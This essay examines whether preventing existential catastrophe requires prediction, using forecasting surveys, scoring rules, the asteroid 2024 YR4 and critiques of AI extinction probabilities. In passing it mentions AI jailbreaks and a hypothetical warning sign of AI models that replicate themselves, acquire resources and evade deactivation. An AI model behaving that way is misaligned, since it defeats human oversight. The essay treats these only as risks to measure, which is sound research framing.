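# Does preventing existential catastrophe depend on predicting it?

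## What it means to forecast an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). A small research field now studies which such risks exist, how large they are and what would reduce them. Much of its output consists of forecasts, such as estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century or the date by which some technology will become dangerous.

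Researchers disagree about how much prevention depends on these forecasts. Many argue that people must foresee a catastrophe that would leave no survivors, because nobody could learn from it afterward. Critics reply that nobody can forecast an unprecedented event well enough to guide policy. Some critics would focus on resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover, whatever the cause. Others want governments and companies to make trigger commitments (also called if-then commitments), which are promises to act if someone observes a stated condition. "Prediction" covers several activities in this debate, and a person can consistently think one of them is hopeless and another is essential.

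### Existential and global catastrophic risk

A pathogen that killed every human being would be an existential catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of worldwide disaster that humanity could survive. Bostrom's example is a world war fought with conventional weapons, from which humanity could recover.

The lower boundary of "global catastrophe" is a convention. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise analysed in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), set it at more than 10% of people dying within five years. Covid falls far short of that. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives a toll of more than 25 million, about 0.3% of the world's population, and does not regard the pandemic as an existential risk. Two people who both forecast "a global catastrophe" may therefore be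 thinking of events whose death tolls differ thirtyfold.

Extinction and existential catastrophe are not quite the same. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Humanity could also survive and still lose its potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes cases where civilisation collapses and never recovers, or reaches technological maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Such outcomes are difficult to forecast because people living through a collapse could not tell for centuries whether it was permanent.

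### Five things called prediction

Hazard identification means recognising that a kind of catastrophe is possible and how it could happen, without giving it a probability. Some people working on the first atomic bomb did this when they worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as a risk at the time because people must act on what they know.

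Experts can also miss a hazard or refuse to consider it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could happen. Manheim then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. All but one came to treat it as possible.

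Hazard identification is the least contested of the five. Someone who thinks every published probability of extinction is worthless can still agree that nobody will screen orders for synthetic DNA until somebody has thought of the misuse. How to deal with hazards missing from every list is still an open question (Bostrom's list has an entry for "something unforeseen"), and resilience has an obvious appeal for these hazards.

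Most of the disagreement is about the next step, assigning a probability to the hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, collected several kinds of forecast from the same people. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is far below the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year.

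A forecaster can be right about a danger but wrong about when it could arrive. Most participants in the survey thought it would be after 2030 before AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems from laboratory work. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team.

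Disagreement about timing can also look like disagreement about whether a risk exists. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Those worried about it gave a 25% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes, the figures were 40% and 30%. The wider definition probably accounts for some of the convergence, but the sceptics also thought AI could do serious harm and expected any disaster to come later.

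Decision-makers can most directly use a forecast of what a policy would do. This is a type of conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if something else happens or somebody adopts a policy. The biosecurity experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The risk falls by about two thirds, and would do so even if both estimates were ten times too high. A critic who distrusts the estimates themselves may therefore still accept the comparison. But the size of the risk matters if the policy is expensive, because removing two thirds of a tiny risk may not be worth the price.

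The remaining kind of forecasting is detecting early signs. An early-warning indicator is an observable event that would raise the probability of a later catastrophe. One example is AI matching the top team on the virology test. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when asked to assume this had happened. People can argue about whether a sign would come early enough, or whether anyone would act on it, without settling the absolute risk.

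The usefulness of watching for a sign also depends on how likely the sign is to appear. Karger's sceptics said that their forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They gave this about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If it did not happen, their forecast would have to fall only to roughly 0.09% to be consistent. The question therefore had a low value of information for them, meaning that knowing the answer before making a decision was not expected to improve the decision much.

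### Where the probabilities come from

A frequentist probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, while a Bayesian probability is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. Human extinction has no repetitions, so forecasts of it are mostly Bayesian. Bostrom's 2013 paper takes the relevant probability to be the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. In his example, even an empty cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to go in if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

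The evidence behind that confidence can come from past frequency, from a model of the mechanism or from expert judgement.

Past frequency is good evidence where a stable process has produced many comparable cases, as with asteroid impacts. With few cases, it easily misleads. Beard and colleagues discuss an event with a true probability of 0.4% a year and a record of 100 years. There is about a 67% chance that the record contains no such event, in which case an analyst who only counts occurrences would underestimate the risk. Counting near misses helps, as does fitting a curve to smaller events and using it to estimate the chance of a larger one. Curve fitting is a common way to estimate tail risk, the risk of a rare and very large loss, but the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. More data cannot provide a past frequency for human extinction, because no human record will ever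 include such an event.

To estimate the probability of an event from past cases, a forecaster must first choose a reference class, the set of cases to count. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests a very low chance that one of them will end it this century. Bostrom argues that this record is little evidence of safety from engineered pathogens or advanced AI, since humanity has no history of surviving those. For nuclear war, the record begins in 1945. Depending on which years the forecaster counts, the record can suggest that humanity is very safe or provide hardly any evidence at all.

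A model of the mechanism works well when people understand the steps that lead to disaster and can measure them separately. The analyst multiplies the probability of each step, given the steps before it. If a laboratory has a 1% chance of an accidental infection in a year, and one such infection in ten starts an outbreak, the laboratory's yearly chance of starting an outbreak is 0.1%. The model also shows which steps someone could block to prevent the disaster. But the estimate can depend heavily on the inputs. Beard and colleagues report that two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from research on modified influenza viruses, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

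Expert judgement is strong where the relevant knowledge is scattered and no adequate record or model exists. People also fall back on it. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that dealt with AI. Forecasting studies usually distinguish domain experts, who specialise in the subject whatever their forecasting record, from superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Nobody in either group, or outside them, has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes.

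In practice the three sources mix, since somebody has to choose the reference class and judge whether the model is any good. That last judgement can dominate the result. Suppose an analysis A puts the chance of a disaster X at one in a billion. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

An analysis might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of a mistake contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. Bostrom concludes that when a risk looks extremely small, most of the danger may come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

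### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. If such a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them should happen. A single outcome is almost no evidence about calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be uninformative, for instance by giving the long-run average rate of rain as the forecast every day.

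Scoring rules, formulas that grade probabilities against outcomes, reward both calibration and informativeness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed here so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. A 10% forecast scores −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 if the event does not happen and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 if it does. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

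The two rules part ways over rare events:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.210 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, even when the event happens, although the first is a hundred times higher. The logarithmic score distinguishes them sharply, but only if the event happens. Nobody would be left to score forecasts after human extinction, so they can only be scored while it hasn't happened. Under that condition the lower forecast always scores better, and a forecast of zero scores perfectly. Researchers can instead score the same people on more ordinary, shorter-term questions, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to establish how success at short-range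 forecasts relates to success at long-range ones.

### The baseline

A risk estimate also needs a stated assumption about what people will do. Suppose engineered pathogens have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century if protective efforts stay as they are, and governments have an even chance of adopting measures that would cut this to 2%. The risk is then 10% if nothing more is done, but 6% when the chance of new measures is included. Two forecasters who agree on all these probabilities could still publish different estimates because they made different assumptions about what people will do.

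Anyone deciding whether to adopt the measures needs to compare the 10% risk without them to the 2% risk with them. The 6% figure already includes a guess about that decision, and a government that relaxed on seeing it would push the risk back towards 10%. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. They suspect this usually overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and policy, though they add that economic development can make global systems more fragile. The one specialist who kept telling Manheim that a billion deaths were impossible argued that public health responses would always be sufficient, so his claim was a forecast about governments as much as about disease.

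Estimates of existential risk can change because the risk itself changes or because we learn more about it. Ord uses climate change to separate the two. Action on emissions has lowered the risk by moving the world away from the worst pathways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowered the estimated probability of extreme warming but didn't make the climate any safer, so only the change in emissions counts as a success for prevention.

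The baseline also determines which forecasts anyone can check. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of catastrophe "if nothing more is done", and governments act in response, the absence of a catastrophe neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, because its condition never held.

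## The case that prevention depends on prediction

People have learned to manage most dangers by suffering from them. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the examples of dangerous animals, poisonous foods, earthquakes, influenza, the Chernobyl accident and two world wars. Such disasters happened many times, and the survivors could change their habits and institutions afterwards. Bostrom argues that nobody can handle existential risks this way, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the first mistake. People would have to anticipate new types of threat and accept the burdens of prevention before anything had gone wrong.

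In his 2013 paper, Bostrom writes that this requires people to see the danger coming, win support for action against a harm that is still hypothetical, and get the precautions sufficiently right on the first attempt. He calls this "a tall order" and thinks few institutions could manage it consistently.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, makes the same argument and adds that humanity must never once fall victim to such a catastrophe. This is a much stricter requirement than doing well on average. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A society that had survived the first 50 centuries might well conclude that its precautions were working.

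Ord thinks trial and error also fails for some disasters that humanity can survive. In an interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he said it works only while people still feel the sting of the last error, which may mean a couple of election cycles. After that, governments lose the will to pay for defences. But he also pointed out that experts had predicted an event like Covid. The forecast existed, but governments lacked the will to prepare.

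### Four premises

Neither writer sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. An existential catastrophe is irreversible, so people cannot use it to correct their mistakes.
2. Safeguards take time to build.
3. Many safeguards work against only one hazard.
4. Money, expertise and political attention are limited.

If all four hold, people need some kind of prediction to protect themselves. Which kind depends on the premise.

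An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so people cannot learn from the catastrophe itself, but they can often learn from something smaller. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, Australian researchers discovered a hazard by trial and error. They were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice, and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom suspects that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

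People can also learn from near misses. Ord opens his book with a Soviet submarine whose captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American warships during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. On the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. This one also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused his consent. But people can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it, and Ord writes that this one came to light only recently.

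Because an existential catastrophe is irreversible, preventing one requires identifying the hazard before the catastrophe happens at full scale, whether through theory, a laboratory accident or a near miss. Theory matters most when a hazard has no smaller version, as with the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

**Safeguards take time to build**, so deciding when to start requires a forecast of when the danger could arrive. If a safeguard takes ten years to build and the danger could arrive in fifteen, work must start within five. This calculation uses the earliest plausible arrival date, which is easier to estimate than the actual date, but the estimate can still be wrong. The biosecurity forecasters who expected AI to match expert virologists only after 2030 would have started too late, because AI had already matched them.

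A nuclear war or a natural pandemic could start this year, so there is no reason to wait to build a worthwhile defence against either. Timing forecasts matter more for technologies that don't exist yet and for safeguards that are too expensive to maintain indefinitely. If a safeguard is quick to build, people can watch for early warning signs instead of forecasting a date.

**Safeguards are specific to particular hazards**, so designers need to understand the hazard in some detail. A spacecraft that deflects asteroids, for example, does nothing about a virus. Designers also need to forecast how much a safeguard would reduce the risk if it were built, because a defence against the wrong mechanism may achieve nothing.

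This is the weakest of the four premises, and Bostrom himself gives exceptions. Disease monitoring, stockpiled antidotes and rehearsed quarantines help against ordinary epidemics, and he expects them to also reduce the risk from existential pandemics, whether natural or engineered. He thinks spending more on them would probably be worthwhile even if we ignored existential risk. In his 2013 paper, he adds that reserves could help people survive a range of extreme scenarios. The larger the share of available protection that works against many kinds of disaster, the less people need to know which one is coming.

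**Limited resources** are what create the need for comparative probabilities. A government with unlimited money could take a list of hazards and fund every safeguard on it. With a fixed budget, it has to compare how much risk each safeguard would remove for its price:

benefit per unit of cost = probability of catastrophe × proportion of the risk removed ÷ cost.

Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars on reducing one of two hazards. Hazard A has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and the money would halve it. Hazard B has a 1% chance, but the money would reduce it by only a fiftieth. Spending on A removes 0.05 percentage points of risk and spending on B removes 0.02, so A is the better choice even though B is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe. If B's probability were actually 3%, B would be the better choice. But if both probabilities were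 ten times too high, A would still be better. A large error that scales every estimate by the same factor therefore doesn't change which choice is best, but a much smaller error in only one estimate can.

This comparison is still necessary if the stakes are as high as Bostrom estimates. In his 2013 paper, he assumes that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save at least 10⁸ lives in expectation. Almost any safeguard that works would be worth buying, so the size of the stakes doesn't help in choosing between safeguards. The calculation also counts possible future lives equally with present ones. Someone who rejects that assumption needs to know the absolute probabilities too, since a small enough risk might not justify the expense.

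The people who make this argument don't claim precise probabilities. Bostrom offered his 2002 ranking of risks as a basis for discussion, and in 2013 he wrote that no rigorous method could give precise probabilities for the most important scenarios. Ord, though, estimated the total risk this century at one in six. Both would say that a risk can be large even if it is hard to quantify. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep a hazard on the list, but it doesn't determine how much of the budget the hazard should get.

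### Asteroids, where the whole chain exists

Asteroid impact is the hazard that people have come closest to being able to predict and then prevent. Astronomers search the sky, calculate orbits and publish impact probabilities, and engineers have tested a way to deflect an asteroid.

In 2002 Bostrom reported that a body at least 1 km across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, or 0.02% per century. An asteroid would probably have to be larger to cause human extinction, perhaps 3 to 10 km across, and impacts of that size are rarer. He considered asteroids one of the lesser existential risks, but one that people could reduce fairly cheaply by funding more surveys.

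For asteroids that nobody has found, astronomers can estimate only an average rate of impact. Once a survey finds one, they can calculate its path and usually rule it out as a threat. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, write that decades of surveys have greatly improved knowledge of the risk from kilometre-sized objects, and that attention is shifting to smaller ones. Surveys mostly replace an average risk with the knowledge that particular objects will miss Earth. A survey prevents a disaster only if it finds an object that is on course to hit and somebody deflects it.

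### The case of 2024 YR4

The ATLAS survey's telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, far too small to threaten humanity but large enough to devastate a region. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes the international effort that followed. Observatories in Arizona, Japan and Australia tracked the asteroid within twelve hours, and the centres that monitor impact risks soon identified a possible collision with Earth on 22 December 2032.

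The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose for several weeks. It crossed 1% on 27 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, under a protocol more than a decade old. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which grades threats from 0 to 10 by probability and size. *2024 YR4* (2026), a study of possible earlier sightings, gives the peak probability as 3.1%, or 1 in 32.

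By then the asteroid was moving away and fading. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in February, and afterward only large telescopes could see the asteroid. According to Micheli and colleagues, observations from the second half of that month lowered the probability of a 2032 impact with Earth and then ruled it out.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 could still have hit the Moon. Strickland (2026), in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*, reports that the chance of a lunar impact was 4.3% by June 2025. Such an impact could have endangered satellites and anyone on the lunar surface. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, astronomers widely assumed that they would have to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again. But a team found two short windows in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to detect it. The telescope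 did detect it, and de Wit and colleagues calculated that the asteroid would pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. They also ruled out any impact with Earth over the next 100 years. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the asteroid will not hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

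The asteroid was on the same path throughout. Early observations determine an orbit only loosely, so the asteroid's possible positions on a given day in 2032 form a long band. The impact probability is roughly the share of that band that the target covers, with more weight on the likelier positions. More observations shorten the band. While the target is still well inside, it covers a larger share, and the probability rises. Usually the band eventually becomes too short to include the target, and the probability drops to nearly zero.

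De Wit and colleagues give the numbers needed to calculate the chance that the asteroid hits the Moon. They describe its future position with a single coordinate, measured in kilometres. To hit the Moon, the asteroid would need a value between −260,500 and −257,870, a strip 2,630 km wide. After the 2025 observations the best estimate was −269,000, with a standard error of 23,000, meaning the true value should be within 23,000 km of the estimate about two thirds of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of the true value being in that strip is 4.2%, close to the published figure.

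The table below keeps the best estimate at −269,000 and changes only the standard error. The 23,000 km row uses the real figure, and the others are hypothetical.

| Standard error (km) | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 2.1% |
| 23,000 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.5% |
| 5,000 | 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.001% |

The probability rises more than sixfold before it collapses, although only astronomers' knowledge changes. The actual Webb observations moved the best estimate to −280,610 and cut the standard error to 720, which put the near edge of the strip about 28 standard errors away.

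The earlier 4% was not a mistake. The new estimate differed from the previous one by only half the previous standard error, well within what astronomers should have expected. Likewise, if the warnings are well calibrated, about 31 of every 32 asteroids that reach a 3.1% chance of impact will miss.

Extrapolating the climb from 1% to 3.1% would also be a mistake. An astronomer who was sure the probability would reach 3.1% should already have said 3.1%. If the 1% estimate was well calibrated, the chance of it ever rising to 3.1% was at most about one in three.

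### Deflection and the cost of waiting

If 2024 YR4 had been on course for Earth, people would have had to deflect it. In 2002 Bostrom thought they would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket if they detected it in time. In 2022 NASA tested a method that needs no bomb. It crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened Dimorphos's orbit.

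*Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) applies the same idea to this asteroid. The change in the asteroid's speed is

Δv = β × V × m ÷ M,

where m is the mass of the spacecraft, M is the mass of the asteroid and V is the spacecraft's impact speed along the asteroid's direction of travel. The factor β allows for debris that flies off backwards and adds to the push. The study uses a value of 3, within the range that scientists measured after DART, and an asteroid mass of 290,000 tonnes. A 100 kg spacecraft with V at 10 km per second would then change the asteroid's speed by about 1 cm per second. That is very little, but over four years a drift of 1 cm per second adds up to about 1,300 km.

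According to the study, a spacecraft weighing tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched in late 2027 or during most of 2028, could shift the asteroid by 1,000 km by 2032. This is less than a sixth of Earth's radius, so it would prevent only a glancing hit. A larger shift would need a proportionally heavier spacecraft.

The difficulty would have been deciding whether to prepare a deflection mission. *2024 YR4* describes 2028, when ground-based telescopes could next see the asteroid, as too late to start preparing one. If the chance of hitting Earth had still been a few percent when the asteroid faded from view in 2025, space agencies would have had to choose between paying for a mission that would probably prove unnecessary and risking having nothing ready. The Webb observations settled whether the asteroid would hit the Moon two years before ground-based telescopes could have. That forecast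 had a high value of information because it arrived while people could still act on it.

The system has not been tested on anything that could cause extinction. A 1 km asteroid with the same density as 2024 YR4 would have about 4,600 times its mass, and would need an impactor heavier by the same factor to change its speed as much. Earlier discovery would help a lot, because the required impactor mass is inversely proportional to the warning time. With forty years of warning, the impactor could be about a tenth as heavy as with four.

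### What other risks lack

Asteroids are unusually easy to forecast because gravity determines almost all of their motion. De Wit and colleagues found that the slight push an asteroid gets from the heat it gives off would increase the uncertainty in their 2032 prediction by only 5%. This is why even critics who reject probabilities for AI catastrophe tend to accept them for asteroids. Nobody has equations that predict the course of an international crisis or the behaviour of a new technology this accurately.

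Astronomers can also learn from many asteroids too small to threaten humanity, such as those that exploded over Tunguska in 1908 and Chelyabinsk in 2013. They have had practice with alarms too. In late 2004, the estimated chance that Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, would hit Earth reached almost 3%. Within days, astronomers found it in archived images from three months before its discovery and ruled out the impact. They can also test a predicted orbit long before a possible impact by checking whether the asteroid appears where they expect. There are few checks of this kind for a forecast of human extinction from engineered disease.

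Finally, people, unlike asteroids, can react to forecasts and safeguards. A forecast about people can therefore change the behaviour it predicts, and the effect of a safeguard depends on how others respond to it. For example, a terrorist who learns that DNA sellers screen their orders can look for a seller that doesn't, and a government that learns of a rival's weapons programme may speed up its own.

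Defending against asteroids is also easier politically. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence for the whole world, whereas a single defector could ruin an agreement to give up a dangerous technology. He also worries that new money for existential risk research would go mostly to relatively minor risks that established disciplines already know how to study, and asteroids fit that description well. Success with asteroids shows that the argument can work in practice, but provides little evidence that people could do the same for the larger risks.

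Even asteroid forecasting may get harder in one respect. New telescopes will find many more small objects, which fade quickly after discovery. De Wit and colleagues expect astronomers will sometimes lack the telescope time to follow them up. Better detection would then produce more alarms that astronomers can't resolve quickly.

### When people predict a danger and it happens anyway

Bostrom qualifies his own argument in his 2002 paper when he discusses a possible nanotechnology arms race. He points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it happened anyway. Each side in an arms race has a strong incentive to build more weapons. Telling both sides where this leads doesn't remove the incentive, and a government that expects its rival to arm has one more reason to arm first.

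The argument therefore also needs the premise that people will act on a forecast and have an effective action available. Bostrom accepts this. His original version requires willingness to take decisive action as well as foresight, and he says in his 2013 paper that foresight won't reduce risk if no effective action is available. The arms race is consistent with his claim that prevention requires foresight, but it weakens the case for spending the next dollar on better forecasts when the obstacle is that nobody can negotiate or enforce an agreement.

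Acting on a forecast can also do harm. Bostrom argued in 2002 that, as a last resort, a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation. In 2013 he warned that people could use speculative risks to justify self-serving aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk overall. A false alarm about a rival's weapons could start a war, whereas the false alarm over the asteroid 2024 YR4 took up some time on large telescopes.

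## The case against basing policy on these probabilities

Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing powerful AI models that anyone can download and modify. People who would have built research or businesses on those models will ask why they have to give them up. If ministers reply that experts see a 3% chance of human extinction from AI, those people will ask where the 3% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a good answer.

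The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. When a costly policy rests on a probability, they argue, the forecaster must be able to explain the number and the policymaker must be able to pass that explanation on to the public. They accept that people can meaningfully give a unique event a probability, but object that the published probabilities of extinction from AI lack the kind of support a government would need.

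### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer can justify a price by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. It has to choose a reference class, such as drivers in the same city or of the same age, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has suggested that people could treat a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

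People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether people would lose control of it. They concede that no reference class is exactly right, so forecasting extinction from AI differs from other forecasting in degree. But they think the difference is large enough to make any probability estimated from past cases useless for policy.

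A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Besides estimating how often large asteroids hit, scientists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The closest equivalent for AI is a calculation of how much computing power a human-level system would need, usually assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid physics. Even a correct calculation would not establish whether people could control the system.

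The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement. In the XPT, the 75th percentile estimate of AI extinction risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it. They argue that training can help people weigh evidence, but can't help much when there is hardly any evidence to weigh. The hundredfold disagreement shows that some of the estimates are badly wrong, but not whether the high or the low ones are.

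### Could a track record expose an exaggerator?

People often trust forecasters who have usually been right, even when they can't explain a forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this can work for extinction. A good record of predicting elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens will land within a year. Long-range forecasts also take too long to score. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, and in some tests on Covid policies it worked as well as ordinary scoring. But it can reward forecasters for agreeing even when none of them has evidence, and the XPT's published medians now give everyone an obvious number to agree on.

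Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring can't catch people who exaggerate rare risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two forecasters, F and G, always know them. F states the true probability every time. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% to an event whose true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of a better average score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's exaggeration.

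The size of these numbers comes mostly from assuming that F and G answer different questions. F might by chance get more events with probabilities near 50%, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly. This luck far outweighs the small benefit of being right about rare events. In a real tournament, organisers can ask everyone the same questions.

If F and G answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability p is below 0.01. F's expected advantage on such a question, under the logarithmic score, is

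p × ln(p ÷ 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.99).

F's average advantage for p between 0 and 0.01 is about 0.0025. Only one question in 100 falls in that range, so F's average advantage over all questions is 0.000025. The chance variation in the difference between their scores is also much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.005 per question, because F and G get identical scores on the other 99 questions.

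After N questions, F's expected lead is 0.000025 × N and its standard deviation is 0.005 × √N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead equals 1.645 standard deviations, so

N = (1.645 × 0.005 ÷ 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000.

With different questions the standard deviation is about 0.7, roughly 140 times larger. N depends on its square, so it becomes about two billion. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, which is why their figure is lower.) The same method gives the rest of this table:

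| Forecasts needed from each forecaster | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures assume that luck follows a bell curve. Under the logarithmic score, F occasionally suffers a large loss when an event happens that F thought very unlikely. Allowing for this raises the two lower figures in that column by about a quarter.

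An ordinary tournament would still miss G's habit, because nobody is going to answer 110,000 questions. But 1,100 questions is feasible if organisers ask only about rare events, such as whether a major earthquake will strike each of many regions in a given month. Larger exaggerations would show up with even fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about forecasters who overestimate one-in-a-million risks by several orders of magnitude, and a few hundred suitable questions would expose those forecasters.

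That doesn't make anyone's extinction forecast trustworthy. A rare-events tournament could show that G exaggerates the risk of earthquakes, but using that result to correct G's estimate of AI risk would require assuming that G exaggerates both risks in the same way. The election forecaster who predicts aliens raises the same problem. The strongest part of the track-record argument is the lack of comparable cases, and the scoring arithmetic adds little.

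### Doing nothing also rests on a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor support AI policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk were negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They also think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on jobs, can be useful, because forecasters can build up a relevant track record on these. Their main worry is how people define the milestones. For example, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by exam performance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy.

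Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction forecasts as a reason to restrict AI development. The obvious reply is that unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, a government that does nothing is still assuming that the risk is too small to justify acting. A reader commenting on their essay asked why policies must be good if the risk is negligible but need not be good if it is high. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently call restrictions "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a forecast about something unprecedented.

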